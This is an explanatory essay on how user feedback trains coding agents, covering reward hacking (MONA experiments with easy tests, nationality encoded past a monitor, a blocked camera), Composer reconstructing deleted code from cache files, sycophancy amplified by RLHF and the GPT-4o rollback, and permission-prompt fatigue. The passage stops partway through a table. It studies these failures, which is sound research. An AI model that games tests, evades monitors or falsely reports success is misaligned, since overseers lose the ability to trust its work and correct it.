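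A company that stores answers from coding sessions could make a similar mistake. Suppose an old version of the agent usually patched at once, and users said yes whenever it read more code first. If the company uses those answers to train a new version that usually writes a test, it could push that version towards reading more code instead, even if that is worse than what it already does. This is another problem with off-policy data, because even an honest yes may mean only "better than last time". If users' standards rise with each release, the approval rate could also stay flat while the agent improves. The evidence for these effects comes from training a virtual dog, but they are plausible for coding agents too.

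A company may not know whether its users are judging a step's immediate benefit, whether it was the right action, or whether it was better than usual. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) prove in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that a variant of COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback. The variant credits each step with the feedback on later steps as well. This is necessary if people judge only immediate benefits, because their feedback on a step then leaves out its later benefits. If they judge whether a step was better than usual, the later scores average out to zero, so including them does no harm.

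The proof assumes that the trainer gives feedback on every step and always means the same thing by it. A developer who answers one prompt every 40 steps doesn't give feedback on every step, and doesn't reliably mean the same thing by each yes. The method also can't correct a developer's mistakes about which action is best.

### Do people judge decisions or results?

Researchers usually train reward models assuming that people comparing two clips of behaviour prefer the one with more total reward within the clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call this total the partial return and give an example where it seems to be a bad guide to people's preferences. One short clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first has the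 higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

The researchers propose that people judge regret instead, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. For a sequence of actions,

regret = Σ [ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ]

The asterisks mean that the agent acts as well as possible from then on. In the patch-or-test example, the best first step has a value of 0.8, so the regret is 0.5 for the patch and 0 for the test.

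Knox and colleagues compared the two theories using 1,812 choices by 50 people. Each person learned the rules of a delivery game, in which a van loses a little money with each move, earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and then repeatedly chose between two short clips. Regret predicted the choices better. It typically gave the option people chose a probability of about 57% (a loss of 0.57), compared with about 54% for partial return (0.62) and 50% for guessing (0.69). People seem to look beyond the end of the clip, but much of what they chose remained unexplained.

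The players knew the rules and the value of everything on the board. Knox and colleagues note that the regret model relies on people recognising good decisions, which people with less expertise are less likely to do. A developer who asks an agent to work in a programming language the developer doesn't know may judge its next step poorly but still be able to tell whether the program works.

Regret compares an action with the best possible one, so a better agent should get the same verdict for the same action. COACH's advantage compares the action with the agent's usual behaviour, so a verdict in an old log may not hold for a better agent. The experiments may disagree because the dog's trainers had watched it for two rounds, whereas the delivery players saw only isolated clips. Coding assistants' users are more like the dog's trainers, since they use the same product day after day.

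A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), applies the idea to chat models. Companies had trained several of these models to maximise the score of each response without considering the rest of the conversation. That would be short-sighted if the score measured only the immediate benefit. But if people's preferences reflect regret, the learned score already accounts for later effects, and choosing the highest-scoring response each time is correct.

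Adding up such scores over a task can go wrong, as it did with the yeses for repeated patches. In theory, the best available step should always score 0 and every other step should score less. But a learned score may rise above 0, and then an agent can get a higher total by going in circles than by finishing. Knox and colleagues trained agents in simulated grid worlds, both by adding up the scores and by choosing the highest-scoring step each time. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which method would do better from whether going in a circle had a positive total score and whether the task was one the agent ought to finish.

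The wording of a prompt may affect which kind of judgement people make. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to steer people towards judging partial return, regret or the change in expected results. The last includes luck, so a bad decision can still be judged well. For example, if an agent deleted a database without asking, the result might be fine only because a backup happened to exist.

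Showing people the relevant numbers brought their choices close to the intended standard, and so did training them to apply it. Changing only the question had a significant effect for some standards in some settings. For one of the standards, the training didn't carry over to a new task, possibly because people were tired. A coding assistant could ask "Was this a sensible next step?" or "Did this solve your problem?", and either would be clearer than "How is Claude doing this session?" But a company couldn't count on users to answer the question as written, and training them all would be impractical.

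### Using approval to supply the foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which combines a short training horizon with approval from someone who looks further ahead. It targets multi-step reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, and in the multi-step kind, an early action makes a later reward easier to get.

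Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action a in situation s to maximise

r(s, a) + E[ all later rewards ]

MONA instead maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The formula leaves out later rewards, so training gives the agent no reason to set up a future reward in a way the overseer wouldn't approve of. The agent can still carry out a long plan, as long as the overseer can see how each step helps.

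One experiment closely resembles the patch-or-test choice. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote up to ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The code earned up to 1 depending on how many of those tests it passed. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but very easy tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests. This held across ten runs of each method.

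In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that cash flow predicted the correct answer 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's with suspicion. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. The MONA model got about the best score possible without using nationality.

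The team also built a small grid world in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game after one box, but the agent can block its view with one box and then push in both. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. With noisier approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to learn the task, but some settings still gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

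For MONA's protection to work, the overseer must approve steps based on whether the plan looks good, before the results are known. If approval depends on how the plan turned out, the agent regains a reason to manipulate the outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions a frozen copy of the model would make, the summaries began to encode nationality again.

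With MONA, however, the agent's foresight can't go much beyond the overseer's. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and recognised how good it was only after the game. An overseer would have disapproved of it, so MONA would probably never have taught it. A coding agent could likewise fail to learn an unusual approach that works. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks within a single step, such as code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

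### Can a busy developer be the overseer?

Permission prompts resemble MONA's approval more than any other prompt a coding assistant shows, because the user answers before the action and the answer applies to that action alone. When the shop's developer refused to let the agent wipe the test database, they foresaw losing an afternoon's typing. A reward for passing tests would not have reflected that loss, because the tests would have passed whether or not the database was wiped.

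A thumbs-up after the work is done fits much less well. The shop's developer gave one to a report that the tests had passed, but an agent that writes its own tests could earn the same approval by writing easy tests. If training passes that reward back to the earlier steps, it recreates the problem in Farquhar and colleagues' programming experiment.

Even at a permission prompt, the user may be deciding only whether an action is safe. The developer could reasonably allow an edit because it is easy to undo, without believing it will fix the bug. MONA's overseer would have to judge whether the edit was likely to lead to a finished task. For the shop's edit, that judgment required considering orders to two addresses, which the developer did only later.

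Not every user has to look that far ahead. Suppose some of the developers in the patch-or-test example do, and approve of each approach as often as it leads to a finished task, while the rest keep to the 90% and 60% rates. If q is the share who think ahead, the average approval is

patch: 0.9 − 0.6q

test first: 0.6 + 0.2q

Training favours the test over the patch if more than 37.5% of developers think ahead (q > 0.375), and the patch if fewer do. Collecting more answers wouldn't change this, because developers who don't think ahead all err in the same direction, so their mistakes don't cancel out.

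Time is a harder obstacle. If a developer spent 30 seconds on each of 40 steps, overseeing the agent would take 20 minutes, possibly longer than fixing the bug by hand. Companies are instead moving toward automatic modes that ask users about fewer actions. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a coding agent, that might be a short plan, such as "write a test for two-address orders, then change the total". The developer could judge it in a few seconds, and one answer would cover several actions.

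Developers can give this kind of feedback without being better programmers than the agent. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares it to the feedback of a sports coach, who can often help athletes without being able to match their performance. But a coach watches the athlete closely, while a developer who has switched to another task may approve a plan just to keep the agent moving.

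### Waiting for the result

If a company asks for feedback only after users have seen the finished work, they don't have to predict anything. Jackson and colleagues expect these verdicts to be rarer but "crisper" than feedback on single edits. In the patch-or-test example, a reward for finished tasks favours the right approach even if every developer prefers to see a patch. It would also allow an agent to discover effective approaches that people don't expect, as AlphaGo did with Move 37.

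But the verdict has to come late enough for faults to show. The shop's missing charge took ten minutes to appear, but some faults take months. By then the developer may not connect the fault with the session, and the company will have replaced the model many times.

Waiting also makes credit assignment harder, because each answer covers more steps. A company that got one answer every 400 steps instead of every 40 would have a tenth as many answers for the same amount of work, and each would be weaker evidence about any particular step.

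Outcome rewards can also encourage the long-range cheating that MONA is meant to prevent. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly by deleting features from programs and having the model rebuild them, with tests to check the result. In one case, the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct a missing interface. The code could pass the tests, but the model had partly avoided the work it was meant to learn. Cursor found these cases with monitoring tools, but a user who saw only a working feature would have had no reason to answer "no".

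### Putting feedback at the point of error

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with a reward for the whole task and used hints to correct the model at the message where something went wrong. For that turn only, training moves the model's probabilities towards those it would have had with the hint in its context. The correction therefore discourages a call to a missing tool without discouraging the hundreds of good calls around it.

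For the shop, the hint might be "An order can have several addresses, so test that case before changing the total." Cursor could insert it at the message where the agent chose to patch. The hint would make the agent more likely to write the needed test at that point, without affecting its correct diagnosis of the back-button bug. A single "no" at the end of 40 steps would make all of them less likely.

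Somebody has to find that point first. Calling a missing tool immediately produces an error message that a program can detect. But the shipping bug produced no error, and the developer complained many steps after the edit that caused the bug. A person or another model would have to read the transcript, trace the missing charge back to the edit and decide what the agent should have done. The hint also works only if the model can already use it, since the target probabilities come from the same model with the hint added to its input. Cursor doesn't report how much the technique contributed to Composer 2.5's improvement.

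Users could make the search easier by judging individual edits or commands instead of whole sessions. A "no" to one edit identifies the step, and a few words of explanation could supply the hint. If the shop's developer could click on the line that totals the order and type "one charge per address", the company would know where the agent went wrong and what it should have done. Fewer people would do this because it takes more effort than clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but each answer would be about one step instead of forty.

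## How well do quick verdicts track good code?

Linking an answer to a single edit helps a company only if the answer is usually right. Even sincere answers can mislead the company, because the people who respond may differ from those who don't, and a hurried developer may approve faulty code.

### Who answers

Most people never press the feedback buttons. The 372 Google developers in *Reading Between the Lines* sent about 36,000 messages over nine weeks and gave about 200 thumbs ratings, or one for every 180 messages. Those ratings came from 2% of their conversations. The developers showed their reactions more often in the messages themselves, where a language model found a negative tone in about 7% and a positive one in about 1%. Like Qwen's engineers, they commented mainly when something was wrong.

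If dissatisfied users are also likelier to click, ratings will understate satisfaction. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 sessions leave the user satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users answer and 5% of the dissatisfied ones do, the company receives 90 good ratings and 50 bad ones, so its record shows 64% satisfaction instead of 90%. Ten million sessions at the same response rates would also show 64%. In general, if q is the true share of satisfied users and dissatisfied users are k times as likely to answer,

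recorded satisfaction = q / (q + k(1 − q))

Companies can often still tell which of two versions is better, even when dissatisfied users answer more often than satisfied ones. If a new version satisfied 92% of users, 70% of the recorded answers would be positive, so the company would still see an improvement. But if the new version's failures were rarer and more infuriating, and 7% of its dissatisfied users answered, only 62% of the answers would be positive and the better version would look worse.

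Uneven response also distorts rewards. Suppose a thumbs-up earns +1, a thumbs-down −1 and silence 0. At the original response rates, an output that satisfies a share q of users earns on average

0.01q − 0.05(1 − q) = 0.06q − 0.05

An output's average score is negative unless it satisfies more than 83% of users. An output that satisfies 80% would therefore score lower than one that nobody rates, such as a bland request for more detail.

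People who rate every output seem to give much more favorable ratings. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), novice software engineering students rated the AI's output in all 962 turns of their work. They rated 82.2% of the outputs perfect and only five outputs seriously wrong. Novices may have missed many faults, and they differ from Google's developers in other ways, so the contrast is only weak evidence about who chooses to give feedback.

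### When reweighting works

A company can partly correct for uneven response rates. It sorts its sessions into groups, such as small edits and debugging, and calculates satisfaction in each group from the ratings. It then averages the results, weighting each group by its share of all sessions instead of its share of the ratings. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026), this works only if, within each group, whether users answer is unrelated to whether the work was good.

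Suppose the 10,000 sessions include 8,000 small edits, which satisfy 95% of users, and 2,000 debugging sessions, which satisfy 70%, so overall satisfaction is 90%. If 1% of users answer after a small edit and 4% after debugging, regardless of whether they are satisfied, the raw satisfaction rate is 82.5%, and reweighting by session type corrects it to 90%. But if 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users answer after both types of session, the raw rate is 64%, and reweighting raises it only to 70%.

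The company can't determine its satisfaction rate from the ratings alone, because it has only two counts and three unknowns, the satisfaction rate and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Its 90 good and 50 bad ratings fit 90% satisfaction if 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users respond. They fit 64% satisfaction equally well if 1.4% of both groups respond.

Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, simulated user ratings on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the measure of true quality. A plain average of the simulated ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical models were still off by 22 to 33 points without outside knowledge of how people respond. With rough estimates of how often a thumbs-up arrives and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh thumbs-up, the error fell to 4 to 13 points. They argue that a company can get both estimates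 from its own feedback channel. However, a log of clicks leaves out dissatisfied users who stayed silent.

To count those users, a company could choose sessions at random and work hard to get an answer from nearly everyone. A sample of 500 would measure a 90% satisfaction rate to within about 3 points. Claude Code already surveys randomly chosen sessions, but users decide whether to respond.

### Does accepting a suggestion mean that it helped?

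Code completion largely avoids the problem of silence, because developers accept or pass over every suggestion they see. The difficulty is what an accept means. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, examined 168,807 suggestions that GitHub Copilot showed to 535 people at Microsoft. They argue that a suggestion should save the developer time, which it does on average only if the chance of an accept is higher than

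(time to check it + time spent waiting) / (time to write the code after a reject − time to edit it after an accept)

For example, if a one-line suggestion takes 2 seconds to check and accepting it saves 8 seconds of writing, the threshold is 25%. For a twenty-line suggestion that takes 30 seconds to check and saves a minute if accepted, it is 50%. A company that gives every accept the same reward and every reject the same penalty applies one threshold to both suggestions.

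Whether developers accept a suggestion also depends on what they are doing at the time. In an earlier study by the same team, 21 programmers reviewed 1,096 suggestions and labelled what they had been doing when each one appeared. A model given only the code, the suggestion and the session's history predicted their decisions with 62% accuracy. Adding the programmer's activity raised its accuracy to 84%.

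Mozannar and colleagues also tested what would happen if a company always showed the suggestion that developers were most likely to accept. They took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and used a model trained on the Microsoft data to score how likely developers were to accept each piece. When the file already contained at least the first line of the solution, the highest-scoring piece came from the first fifth of the solution in more than 60 problems and was a single token in at least 40.

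A short suggestion has fewer chances to be wrong. If each line has an independent 90% chance of suiting the developer, a seven-line suggestion has a 48% chance of suiting them throughout. The scoring model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short. Still, GitHub ran into the same bias towards short suggestions when it optimised Copilot for acceptance.

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, compared acceptance with how quickly people finished tasks. They gave 243 participants, mostly students, 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could. Some had no AI, some had completions and some had a chat assistant. The table compares three models, with times that combine completion and chat users. People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task.

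| Model | Completions accepted | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | −78 seconds |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | −64 seconds |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | +10 seconds |

Users accepted the fewest suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and rated it the least helpful, yet they finished faster with it than with the smaller CodeLlama model. Most groups had 25 to 35 people, so some of these differences, including the gap between 5% and 9%, could be due to chance. The evidence on speed is firmer for chat, where people using the larger CodeLlama model finished tasks 22.8% faster than people using the smaller one, although they copied code from its replies no more often.

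The same experiment suggests that whether developers keep accepted code is a better signal than whether they accept it. Developers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. When the team checked whether accepted code was still in place after 15, 30 and 60 seconds, code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b had survived more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the order in speed. This supports GitHub's use of retained characters and Cursor's measure of edits that stay in the codebase, though a minute is a short test of code quality.

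### Do developers know when AI saves them time?

A session rating records a broader impression than an accept does. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested one such impression in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

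The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI than when they couldn't.

Each developer gave one estimate after the whole study and had to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI, which is harder than noticing whether a fix works. Even so, the slowdown is a good reason not to treat "good" in a session survey as evidence of time saved. It doesn't show that the AI wrote bad code, since the developers could correct the code before submitting their work.

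METR began a second trial in August 2025, when developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February, METR (2026) reported on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Both margins include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

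METR considers the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore lost people and tasks that probably had the most to gain from AI, and METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger. Thumbs ratings have a similar bias if satisfied users tend to stay silent.

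Developers now report much larger gains. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of three times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. Agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to their effect today. Neither the second trial nor the survey establishes whether developers have become better at judging that effect.

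### Faults that users don't see

Developers can time their work, but security flaws are harder to notice because insecure code often works well in normal use. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Of these, 33 could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model (not the company's current agent of the same name). This group wrote insecure solutions more often than the other 14 on four of the five tasks, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

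Professionals using a later model had similar trouble recognising insecure code. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional developers complete one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without AI. The researchers told them security would count. Copilot helped them write code that worked, but it didn't significantly improve security. Only two participants mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, and many didn't realise their finished code was insecure.

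One of the mistakes the researchers looked for is accepting any digital certificate, which a server uses to prove its identity. Code with this mistake connects at the first attempt, but an attacker can pose as the server and read the traffic. A developer who tried it would see it working and might well answer yes in good faith. Code that checks the certificate could get a no because the test server's certificate had expired.

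Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on AI-written assertions, which are statements that should hold when a program runs. The programmers judged them badly and with too much confidence, and plain-language explanations did not help overall. A clear report from an agent may also do little to make a thumbs-up more accurate.

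Users have some sense of how well they understand their code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that people who worked with a coding agent understood their code less well than people who used a chatbot, but participants who felt they understood their code generally did better on questions about it and on a task that extended it. A company could therefore ask users how well they understood a change and give less weight to approval from those who say they understood it poorly.

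Other faults appear only after developers have answered the prompt. Suppose 20 of every 100 edits are faulty, and developers notice the faults in 5 of them before they answer. They approve the other 95 edits, 15 of which (16%) are faulty. If a week of use exposes faults in 10 more, a company that waited a week before training on the answers could withdraw those 10 approvals. Of the 85 approved edits left, 5 (6%) would be faulty. In that week, however, Cursor's five-hour cycle could have produced more than 30 new versions of the model.

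### Approving out of habit

Permission prompts have a different problem, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. After approving many requests, people stop paying close attention to them. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

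Anthropic also commissioned a direct test of how closely people read permission prompts. The 1,053 paid testers thought they were in a general coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

A rough calculation shows that a yes is only weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and users approve 97% of the safe commands and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. After a yes, the chance that the command is dangerous falls from 1% to 0.9%. After a no, it rises to only 4.4%, so about 96% of the rejected commands are safe.

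The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when they have something to lose. The shop's developer, for instance, noticed the request to wipe the database. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But users take shortcuts in real sessions too. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

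Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. A fair coin toss carries one bit of information. An answer that is yes 61% of the time can carry up to 0.96 bits, compared with 0.19 bits for an answer that is yes 97% of the time. Some users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, but the difference strengthens the case for asking about short plans instead of single commands.

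### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Mistaken clicks would matter much less if they were random. Suppose users press the wrong button a share e of the time, regardless of the code's quality. If they would otherwise approve a share q of edits, they now approve

e + (1 − 2e)q

As long as e is below 50%, the better of two models still gets more approval on average. With e at 20%, a 10-point difference between the models shrinks to 6 points, and the company needs about 2.8 times as many answers to detect it. With e at 40%, the difference shrinks to 2 points, and the company needs about 25 times as many, which a product with Cursor's traffic could collect.

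More answers don't help if users make the same mistake about the same kind of code. Suppose an agent can write the code for the shop's order total in a plain style that is correct 90% of the time or a polished style that is correct 70% of the time. Developers approve 90% of the correct code in either style. They also approve 20% of the faulty plain code, where mistakes are easy to see, and 80% of the faulty polished code. The plain style gets 83% approval and the polished style gets 87%. A million answers would only make the company more certain of the wrong conclusion that the polished style is better, and a model trained on them would learn to write code with faults that are harder to see.

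### Training on feedback from ordinary chats

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried training on feedback that contains both kinds of error. They took general conversations from two public collections. In LMSYS-chat-1M, people tested and compared models. In WildChat, users got free access to GPT models for everyday tasks in return for sharing their chats. A language model labelled users' follow-up messages as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither.

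In both LMSYS and WildChat, requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. Many of those in LMSYS came from users who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it to encourage it. In WildChat, though, the requests that earned praise were also the best written.

Liu and colleagues first trained on these labels with KTO. One small model, Mistral-7B, improved or stayed about the same. Another, Vicuna-7B, hardly changed on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, but it did worse on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. Its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on the LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 after training on the WildChat feedback.

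To use the content of the complaints, the researchers then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new responses to requests that had drawn complaints, either with or without being given the complaint. They trained the small models to imitate these responses. The table shows the results with WildChat data.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
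|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New responses to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New responses to criticised requests, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New responses to criticised requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave the best results on the short questions, but worse results than hiding the complaint on the harder WildBench requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users have already spelled out what they want, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

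The labelling model also made errors. When the researchers compared its labels with those of people who read whole conversations, it had found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was feedback. Better labelling might have produced better training data from the same chats.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that researchers have also underrated feedback because AI judges miss the improvements it brings. They inserted errors into good answers to 500 hard questions, many of them about code. One error changed a command that deleted inactive users' accounts into one that deleted everyone's. When revising the answers without help, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors and the smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7%. With feedback explaining the fix, they fixed 95.6% and 77.9%.

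The team then looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error. The judge, a stronger Gemini model, chose the corrected answer 80.9% of the time when Qwen3-8B had written the revisions, but only 54.6% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had. Errors that one strong model couldn't find unaided were apparently also hard for another to detect.

This may explain some of Liu and colleagues' disappointing results, since GPT-4 scored their models. It can't easily explain all of them, because GPT-4 also gave the models trained with complaints their high MT-Bench scores. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions of single answers and didn't train a model.

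Feedback from real conversations also improved the revisions, but the evidence is weaker. The automatic check of whether a revision had addressed the complaint agreed poorly with human reviewers. An AI filter also classified only 47.9% of the complaints as applying to everyone who made the same request. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. Training on that complaint as a correction would teach the model to give vegan recipes to people who hadn't asked for them.

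In another test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave models feedback similar to a thumbs-down, telling them only that an answer contained a problem. On a smaller set of questions, this raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 89.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 49.2% to 59.5% for Qwen3-8B, about a third of the gain from feedback that explained the fix. However, the researchers had put an error in nearly every answer, so the warning was almost always true, which a company can't assume about a real thumbs-down.

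## What does a model learn when approval is the target?

A hurried developer who approves a faulty edit has misjudged one piece of code. If a company then trains a model on that approval, the mistake can affect other people's code too, because training makes the model produce more of whatever gets approved, even when the approval was a mistake. A type of faulty edit that developers used to approve only occasionally can then become common in the model's output.

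### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a bias in people's verdicts grows during training. They study sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy, but much of their mathematics applies to any behaviour. Training commonly aims for a high reward while penalising the model for moving far from its starting point. The policy that does best under this compromise is

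π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(b · r(x, y)) / Z

Here π_base is the starting model, r is the reward, b is how hard training pushes for reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has failed to fix a bug and nothing on the screen shows the failure. The starting model admits the failure 95% of the time and claims success 5% of the time. Users approve 30% of the admissions and 80% of the false claims, and the reward is the approval rate. Training then multiplies the odds of a false claim by e^(0.5b).

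| Training pressure (b) | Share of false claims |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 10 | 89% |

The users approve the same share of the false claims they see in every row, but they see far more false claims in the last row than in the first.

Shapira and colleagues prove that light training makes a behaviour more common if the responses that show it earn a higher average reward than those that don't. Under heavier training, a few responses with extreme rewards can matter more than the average. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model had claimed success only once in 1,000 failures, the heaviest training in the table would have produced 13% false claims instead of 89%. In the team's computational experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration.

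### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's second account is more specific. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update as a whole weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. But it doesn't attribute the problem to the ratings alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial when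 tested separately. OpenAI called this an early assessment.

Changes to a model's reward that are harmless alone can do harm together. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If only one new signal is added and makes up a quarter of the total reward, the frank answer still scores 0.075 higher overall. If both are added at a quarter each, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher, a problem that a team testing each signal separately would miss.

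Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in its A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call.

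The A/B test was a poor check on this reward because OpenAI's A/B tests also rely partly on thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to get thumbs-ups would do well on those ratings whether or not its answers had improved.

The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

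OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results were good and the evidence was only qualitative.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its other offline tests and A/B experiments, and better evaluate whether models follow its published principles of behaviour.
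- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI had also promised in its first statement to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Outsiders can read release notes, but they can't easily check how much weight a tester's doubts get when A/B results are good. OpenAI did not specify in either account whether thumbs ratings stayed in the reward after the rollback.

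### A reward made of hearts

OpenAI gave no figures for the effect of its thumbs reward, but Meta has published figures for a similar reward that it tested on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users can attach to a response. About one response in 1,000 gets one.

The team trained a reward model on a million responses to predict which would receive a heart, treating every response without one as a negative example. It then trained three versions of a chat model, Llama 3 70B, with rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, varying only the weight of the heart reward. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

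| Weight of heart reward | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
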